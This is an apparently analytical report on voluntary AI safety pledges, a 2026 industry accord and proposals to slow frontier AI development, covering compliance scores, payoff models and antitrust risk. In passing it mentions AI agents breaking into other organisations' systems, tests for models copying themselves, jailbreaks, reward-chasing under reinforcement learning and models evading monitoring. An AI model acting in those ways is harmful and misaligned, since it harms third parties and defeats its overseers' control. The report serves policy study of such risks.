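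The eight companies in the second round kept about three-quarters as many promises in total as the original seven. They had more than 15 months to publish something before the researchers scored them, so lack of time doesn't convincingly explain their lower scores. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories mostly build on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

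For reasons unrelated to the White House, scores also differed between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and other companies. The forum's six members averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members comply, but it may equally have attracted companies that were already more careful.

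Securing model weights had the lowest score of the eight promises, an average of 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, among them Meta and Nvidia, and none met all three indicators. (The results section prints 22.9 per cent, but that is too high for the scores it describes. Eleven zeros, three scores of two-thirds and two of one-third average 17 per cent.)

These scores measure public disclosure, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its score. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company could be guarding its model weights well without saying so, which can be sensible because describing the defences might help an attacker. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and it doesn't show that the company broke its promise.

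High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that generate images or sound, so those companies met the promise without doing anything. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step that fitted the wording. Meta, for instance, earned the child protection point for working with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

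Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, gives some evidence of how the companies behaved. They had promised rewards for outsiders who reported weaknesses in their AI systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered such rewards but excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that these schemes arguably complied. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledge specifically mentioned this. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks without human help, which could be a first step towards self-copying.

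Neither account shows how much of what the companies did was because they had signed. All 16 published descriptions of what their models could do, but companies selling models would do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared risk information with the government, through agreements that gave a public institute access to their models. That was a more substantial step, but they might have taken it without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each promise six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can tell what changed.

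### Seoul: a strict promise that each company interprets

Sixteen companies from Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East signed the Seoul commitments, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. They agreed to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models, and promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

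As written, this was the most demanding promise in any of the four pledges, because keeping it could require a company to give up an entire model. But each company decides what counts as a sufficient reduction in risk, much as each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement. Developers with different thresholds can therefore all keep the promise while accepting very different risks.

The promise to publish is easy to check. By the end of 2025, at least ten of the original sixteen companies had published a safety policy of this kind. Finding out whether these policies affect decisions is much harder. If a company never reports a risk above its own threshold, its models may be safe, its tests may be poor, or its threshold may be too high to matter.

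xAI, Zhipu AI and the largest American developers all signed. A strict promise evidently does not keep companies away when they control what it means. The Seoul commitments are therefore a poor test of whether companies would accept a requirement of the same strictness from an outside regulator.

### The EU code: a shortcut to legal compliance

Unlike the other three pledges, the EU code describes one way to fulfil existing legal duties, which the AI Act imposes on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. UGGC Avocats, a French law firm, summarised the code's three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such companies. They call for up-to-date technical documentation, respect for copyright holders who have reserved their rights, and a contact point for complaints. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models that could cause "systemic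 risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers of these models must maintain a safety framework and identify how a model could cause serious harm.

Signing is voluntary, but the Act lets signatories demonstrate compliance with the duties the code covers by following it. UGGC Avocats describes this as a presumption of compliance, though the Act reserves a formal presumption for companies that follow official European standards. A company that does not sign must prove compliance another way, and the Commission has announced that it will check such companies more closely. Breaking the Act can cost a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (Euronews, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*, 2026).

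In the coalition models, an outsider saves the full cost of contributing, but a company that stays out of the EU code saves much less because the law still applies to it. Signing benefits a company if the easier proof of compliance and lighter checks are worth more to it than whatever the code requires beyond the law. The EU can therefore attract members either by requiring less in the code or by putting outsiders at a greater disadvantage, as Nordhaus proposed to do with tariffs.

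OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on 18 July 2025. His two main objections, which UGGC Avocats quotes in full, were that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He also warned that the EU's approach would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

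The complaint that the code goes beyond the Act fits the theory that demanding requirements keep parties out. Legal uncertainty is a different obstacle. A company may turn down an agreement that would probably cost it little if it cannot rule out a later interpretation that would be expensive to comply with. In that case, making the code clearer might do more to attract the company than making it less demanding.

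Kaplan also mentioned a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to delay the Act. Those businesses were objecting to the law, which would have applied to Meta whether or not it signed the code. Meta may have refused to sign partly because it wanted to support the campaign against the law. If so, it might have refused even a much lighter code.

xAI took a middle course and announced that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. It supported that part but objected to other parts of the code, particularly the copyright rules. Because the code came in separate chapters, the EU could set different terms for one reluctant party, as Gilligan suggested for treaties, and it gained a signature on safety from a company that might otherwise have rejected the whole document.

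In July 2026 Meta signed a narrower EU code, which covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. The company and the sponsor were the same as in 2025, so this is a closer comparison than most. Meta's decision is consistent with the idea that it will accept a smaller request. But the two codes cover different subjects, and Meta had had a year to see how the Commission treated companies that refused to sign.

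### The accord of September 2026

The accord takes up one page, plus another for the signatures. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking into other systems.
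2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may give them some protection under competition law when they discuss safety.

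Most commentators thought the four layers added little. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* concluded that the layers did not appear to go much further than frontier developers' existing promises. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had recently said they would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reported that several of the companies had already committed to independent evaluators.

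The government was also testing models before the accord. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that allowed a federal centre to evaluate companies' models before release and study them afterwards. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials to discuss a framework for frontier models. The government did not publish the framework, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Outsiders therefore cannot fully compare the accord with what the companies had already agreed to do.

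AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* went further, arguing that every signatory already had all four layers in place. That is probably an exaggeration. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They would hardly need a deadline if they all already had the auditors the accord called for. If a company has so far only said it would hire an auditor, its promise also goes beyond its existing practice.

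The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord originally had no timetable, so its terms became firmer after the companies joined. None of the six appears to have left, although the December announcement lists SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. The new dates mostly determine when the companies will do what they had already promised, and it is too early to say whether they will do so on time.

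The choice of auditor matters as much as the date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and an auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Critics quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* complained that the text leaves terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined, so an auditor has no fixed standard to apply.

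### Were low terms needed to get six signatures?

Zuckerberg defended the modest terms as a way to get broad support. According to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), he told reporters the accord was a start, and one "that the whole industry could come to". News reports identified him as its main author. He had discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before, then circulated a draft. Huang helped gather support.

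Meta's signature is weak evidence that the low requirement attracted it, because a company that drafts an agreement can be expected to choose terms it likes. Zuckerberg could keep the requirement low if the others wanted a joint statement more than a strict one, as a member of the Magdeburg experiment could by making a low proposal.

Other signatories might have accepted more demanding terms. Earlier in September, Amodei had called for binding rules, outside audits and permanent evaluators inside companies, and both Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expressed support. AI Central concluded that the accord's terms were weaker than what any signatory had publicly demanded. If those demands were sincere, some companies would have done more than the accord required. Harstad warned of the same problem with EU states that would join a climate treaty anyway.

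But a company may call for a law that binds every competitor and still refuse the same duties in a voluntary pledge. It may be unwilling, for example, to slow down for an audit that its rivals can refuse. The September statements show what these companies said they would accept under common rules, not that six companies would have signed a stricter accord.

Not all of the industry signed, either. Nearly two dozen executives attended the lunch where Trump announced the accord, but Hindustan Times lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir among those who did not sign.

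Not all of these absences are refusals. A pledge about training frontier models had little to do with the main business of AMD, which makes chips, or Palantir, which sells software that relies largely on other companies' models. Nvidia, also mainly a chip company, did sign, but it trains its own models. The pledge was more relevant to Microsoft and Amazon. Both train general-purpose models, although not among the strongest, and sell access to other developers' frontier models. They also belong to the Frontier Model Forum and had signed all three earlier pledges.

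The burden of the four layers does not easily explain their absence, since they had accepted more detailed promises before. They may have seen little to gain from signing. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to address public concern about AI without new government rules. If it succeeds, every AI company avoids those rules, including the ones that did not sign, so Microsoft and Amazon can benefit without hiring an auditor. They may also have had too little time to approve the text, which their rivals had circulated only days earlier.

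### Can a broken pledge count as deception?

None of the three pledges outside the EU carries its own penalty, but in the United States a company that breaks one might face a case under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Jung (2026) explains in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* that deception means a false statement, an omission or another practice that misleads a reasonable consumer to that consumer's detriment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, has long applied it to companies that break promises in their privacy policies.

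The same rule could cover a safety pledge, depending on its wording. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies examines the accord. Its signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official would have cut both words, because a company that never hires an auditor could still believe that it should, and nobody could prove otherwise.

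The last sentence of the accord is firmer. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They also write that the four steps will give their customers and the public confidence in the technology. A regulator could use those lines to argue that the companies made a promise and meant customers to rely on it. It would still need to show that a company broke the promise and that this misled customers in a way that harmed them. A missed date for hiring an auditor would be much easier to prove than a breach of a vague phrase such as "robust internal controls".

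The FTC seems willing to bring cases over false statements. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports that the agency has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that allegedly deceive consumers about them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the agency was investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, so it does not yet show that a broken pledge alone would be enough for a case.

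Even an uncertain legal risk raises the expected cost of signing. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a pledge would cost a company $10 million and losing a deception case would cost it $100 million. A company that plans to break the pledge and has a 15 per cent chance of losing such a case has an expected loss of $15 million, which is more than the $10 million it would save. An honest company might still have a 2 per cent chance of losing, perhaps because it misread a vague promise, so its expected loss would be $2 million.

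The risk therefore deters cheats much more than honest companies, which should make a signature more credible. But an honest company must gain another $2 million from membership before it will join. The additional risk is probably small for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they had already made similar promises elsewhere. It would be larger for a company that had promised nothing before.

Legal risk also gives signatories a reason to ask for weak wording. A company's lawyers can reduce its exposure by replacing "will" with "should", without changing the list of safety measures. Wang and colleagues instead recommend precise promises and public evidence that companies have kept them. This would make pledges more useful, but it would also make broken promises easier to prove in court, so fewer companies may be willing to sign.

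### What four pledges can show about asking less

The next table shows how seven large AI developers responded to each pledge. It leaves out companies that mainly do something else, so that differences in signature counts do not simply reflect how many kinds of company each sponsor approached.

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
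| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Meta | yes | yes | no | yes |
| xAI | no | yes | in part | yes |

The accord and the EU code each have full signatures from five of the seven companies, and xAI's partial signature puts the EU code slightly ahead. If asking less reliably brought in more members, the accord should have more. All seven companies signed the Seoul commitments, although these contain the strictest promise. xAI's absence in 2023 hardly counts as a refusal, because it had announced its existence only nine days before the first companies signed.

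These 28 decisions are much weaker evidence than 28 independent ones would be. The same seven companies made all of them, and they watch one another. The pledges came from two American administrations with opposite views on regulation, an international summit and the EU. Public concern about AI was also far greater in 2026 than in 2023. Any of these differences could have changed a company's decision, and four pledges are too few to separate their effects from the effect of what each pledge required.

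The pledges are also hard to rank by how much they require, since neither the page count nor the number of promises measures that. The accord has the shortest list, but its third layer calls for an outside audit of each company's controls, which none of the earlier American pledges spelled out as clearly. The EU code is the most detailed, but much of it restates what the law already requires.

Meta's choices suggest that enforcement may matter more than strict wording. It accepted the strict Seoul promise, which it could interpret for itself, and the accord it helped write, but refused the code that would have given a regulator detailed measures to hold it to. Its signature on the EU's labelling code complicates this explanation, because a law also backs that code. Perhaps Meta accepts legal exposure when the subject is narrow enough for it to predict the consequences.

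xAI's response to the EU code is the cleanest comparison in the record, because the company, the sponsor and the date were the same for every chapter. It accepted the chapter on safety, which was written for the most powerful models, and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to far more companies. A sponsor that had responded by relaxing the safety chapter would have given up protection without removing xAI's objections.

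## Agreements to slow AI development: a much larger request

Most of the pledges in the previous section asked companies to test their models, publish policies or hire auditors. An agreement to slow development, which its supporters call "pacing", asks them to give up time, and they have little to spare. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that waits three months while its rivals carry on could lose its whole lead.

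### Endorsing a slowdown and accepting one

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse the letter without giving anything up. thezvi considers this limited request one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to act.

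Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

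Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk replied only "Dario is right." Altman promised to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had, but did not commit OpenAI to any particular pace. Admitting evaluators was the least demanding part of the plan, and the only part to which either company had committed.

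By November Amodei wanted Congress to impose the rest. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists his principles for a law, which include mandatory testing, resident evaluators and government power to block dangerous models. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. He argued that voluntary rules are not enough because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. A law would also cover all his American rivals, so he would not have to persuade them to join.

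### A limit on capability

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a certain capability until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that narrows the next word down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure means better predictions.

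Developers usually work with the logarithm of this number. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports OpenAI's own results as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that he did not specify the milestone that would allow developers to pass the limit, or who would check that they had reached it.

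A common limit would require more of some developers than of others. If it were set at 0.75, OpenAI would have to stop almost at once, while a developer at 0.82 could keep improving and catch up. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, backed the proposal and announced that Microsoft's base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. His response suggests that rivals are willing to share measurements. It is weaker evidence that they would stop, because Microsoft would have to stop later than OpenAI.

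Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that perplexity alone is a poor basis for a limit. Developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. But much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage when it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an internal Anthropic index.

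| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Developers could therefore stay within such a limit and still make their models more capable by other means. Kaplan worries that they would rely even more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores.

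Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, and he proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan's figures are therefore a reason not to rely on perplexity alone, and Kaplan doesn't reject common standards. He would combine tests of finished models, attempts to measure how well they evade monitoring, resident auditors and a waiting period. That combination would be harder to game, but rivals would have more to argue about when setting the limit.

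### Six weeks and fourteen days

Some developers have slowed down without an agreement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

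The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time Anthropic's steps would gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

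| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
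| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research | Lifland |

In the model, the six-week delay gains so little time because other research continues. Staff can keep improving their training methods, so a run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. The estimate implies that the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only 5 to 7 per cent of its length. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

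A waiting period slows the research itself, because developers can't use their best model for it until the wait ends, and each new model has its own waiting period. But Gould and Bostock point out that developers continue the research with the best model already in use, which is only a little weaker.

These estimates are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes, and they rely on a forecast in which AI takes over more and more of the work of developing AI. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The precise numbers therefore deserve little confidence, though the reason for the difference between the two measures is plausible.

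Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for a company whose rivals are so close. He may be right about the cost to Anthropic, even if the delay gains the world only a few days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that it cost much, because Anthropic kept releasing products and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capability levels. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not achieve that, so developers who share his aim would have to accept a much larger request.

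### Making the promise depend on rivals

A simple example with invented figures shows why a large request can fail when each developer considers it alone but succeed when each agrees on the condition that the others do too. Suppose three equally strong developers are deciding whether to pause. Each month that one of them pauses lowers the risk of a disaster, a benefit worth 1 point to each of the three. The developer that pauses loses 2 points in delayed income and another 3 points to each rival that carries on.

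| Developers that pause | Monthly payoff to each that pauses | Monthly payoff to each that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pause | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 4 |
| 2 | −3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | none carry on |

A developer that pauses alone for three months loses 21 points. Asking it to pause for only one month reduces the loss to 7 points but gives it no reason to agree. An agreement between two of the three developers doesn't work either, because both would lose ground to the third.

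Now suppose each developer promises to pause only if both of its named rivals do. If one refuses, nobody pauses and everyone gets 0. If all three sign, each gains 1 point per month of the pause, so each has a reason to sign. A three-month pause is then worth more than a one-month pause, so asking for less would make the agreement less attractive. As in the threshold experiments, the condition has to cover enough parties that nobody can benefit by staying out.

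Companies have written conditions about rivals into their policies, though mainly to protect themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and said it would announce any such change. This limits how far OpenAI can fall behind such a rival, but it promises nothing in return to rivals that keep their safeguards.

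Anthropic's first slowdown pledge came closer to the conditional promise in the example, because it applied only if every rival slowed too. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. The criticism is fair if the condition covers every company that trains models. A condition that names only the two or three closest rivals would be easier to meet, as long as the companies left out are too far behind to take advantage.

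An agreement can also call for a pause only after a particular event. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. The others would learn of the failure and pause related work until suitable precautions were in place. Developers give up little when they sign such an agreement. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a three-month pause, for example, the expected pause is about 18 days. A developer that discovers a danger also has less reason to hide it if its rivals must stop too.

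An exit clause can limit what honest developers lose. Suppose the three developers agree to pause for six months, and any of them may resume as soon as it discovers that another has cheated. Each gains 6 points if everyone complies. If one cheats and the others notice after a month, each honest developer loses 3 points, so signing is worthwhile if the chance of cheating is below two in three. If the others noticed only at the end, they would lose 18 points each, and signing would be worthwhile only if the chance of cheating were below one in four.

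Short terms reduce these losses but also give a cheat less to lose. A cheat earns 8 points a month until the others find out and nothing afterwards. In a six-month agreement, cheating earns more than complying unless the others find out within about three weeks. In a one-year agreement, they have about six weeks to find out. Developers could discourage cheating in a short agreement by paying deposits that cheats forfeit, as in the refund scheme that Gersbach and colleagues proposed for climate treaties. If discovery takes two months, a cheat in a six-month agreement earns 16 points instead of the 6 it would earn by complying, so losing a deposit of more than 10 points would make cheating worse than complying.

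### Checking that a rival has slowed

These calculations depend on how quickly rivals can detect cheating, and at present they would have trouble detecting it at all. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for its delayed training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, but outsiders can't check the dates.

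Resident evaluators could check whether companies keep an agreement to slow development. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that development there was advancing roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying it could help competitors. Each company also decides whether to give groups like METR access, and could withdraw that access when it mattered most.

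If rivals in a pacing agreement trusted an evaluator, and the agreement guaranteed the evaluator access to that evidence, the evaluator could tell them whether a member had paused and keep the details secret.

A waiting period is easier to check than a general promise to slow down. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's learned numbers, and it changes if they change. The developer could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor could later confirm which version the developer was using and when it had sent the hash. But this would not reveal a model whose hash the developer had never sent, so the auditor would also need access to the developer's computers.

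### Developers outside the agreement

The conditional agreement can also fail if a strong developer is left out. Suppose a fourth developer, as strong as the other three, keeps developing AI while they pause. Each member loses another 3 points a month to it, which turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 2. The agreement is still worthwhile only if the outsider takes less than 1 point a month from each member.

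A country outside the agreement that is far behind may gain little ground at first. Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A pause of a few weeks might therefore be possible without China, but the year or two he hoped for would be longer than that lead. He would try to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and leaves more room to slow down.

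Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this would probably require an agreement with China. He recommends that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This is in effect a pause with an exit clause, but the United States would bear the burden of going first.

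Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's support for chip restrictions made the proposal easy to interpret that way. Measures that would protect an American slowdown from Chinese competition may therefore make it harder to bring China into the agreement.

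Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies is not enough. Citing arms control as a model, it proposes a United Nations process to design checks that work even when states distrust each other. The oil tanker rules worked once violations became easy to see, but an AI training run is much harder to see than a tanker's ballast tanks.

### Antitrust law

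On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

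Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Supporting an essay is very different from agreeing on a pace, so the plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that a deal existed. A deal would be much easier to prove if the companies exchanged promises to slow down on condition that the others did. Antitrust law therefore makes conditional promises risky, although they give developers the strongest reason to join. Developers remain free to take unilateral steps, but these gain little time.

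Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output or innovation, and that existing protection for joint research would cover only part of it. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei asking for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption.

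Several current and former officials reply that companies don't need one. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Its current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. This is a good answer for companies that want to share warnings about security flaws, which a 2014 government policy on cybersecurity already addresses. However, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the policy doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would largely avoid the question, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than an agreement among themselves.

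### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Critics also suspect that the leading developers want rules that will keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. AI Central makes a similar complaint about the September accord, whose signatories wrote that its measures might eventually become law. If the measures did become law, smaller developers would have to build controls that the signatories already largely had.

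The complaint is strongest when a proposal requires audits, risk reports and resident evaluators, because a large company can spread those costs over more revenue. Amodei would apply his law only to frontier companies. That would spare small developers, but they would face the costs just as they became strong enough to challenge the leaders.

A limit on capability has nearly the opposite effect, since weaker developers can catch up while the leaders wait. The leaders could still benefit if the limit let them all spend less on training while customers paid the same prices. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to propose a limit it would reach first, as OpenAI probably would under Pachocki's plan.
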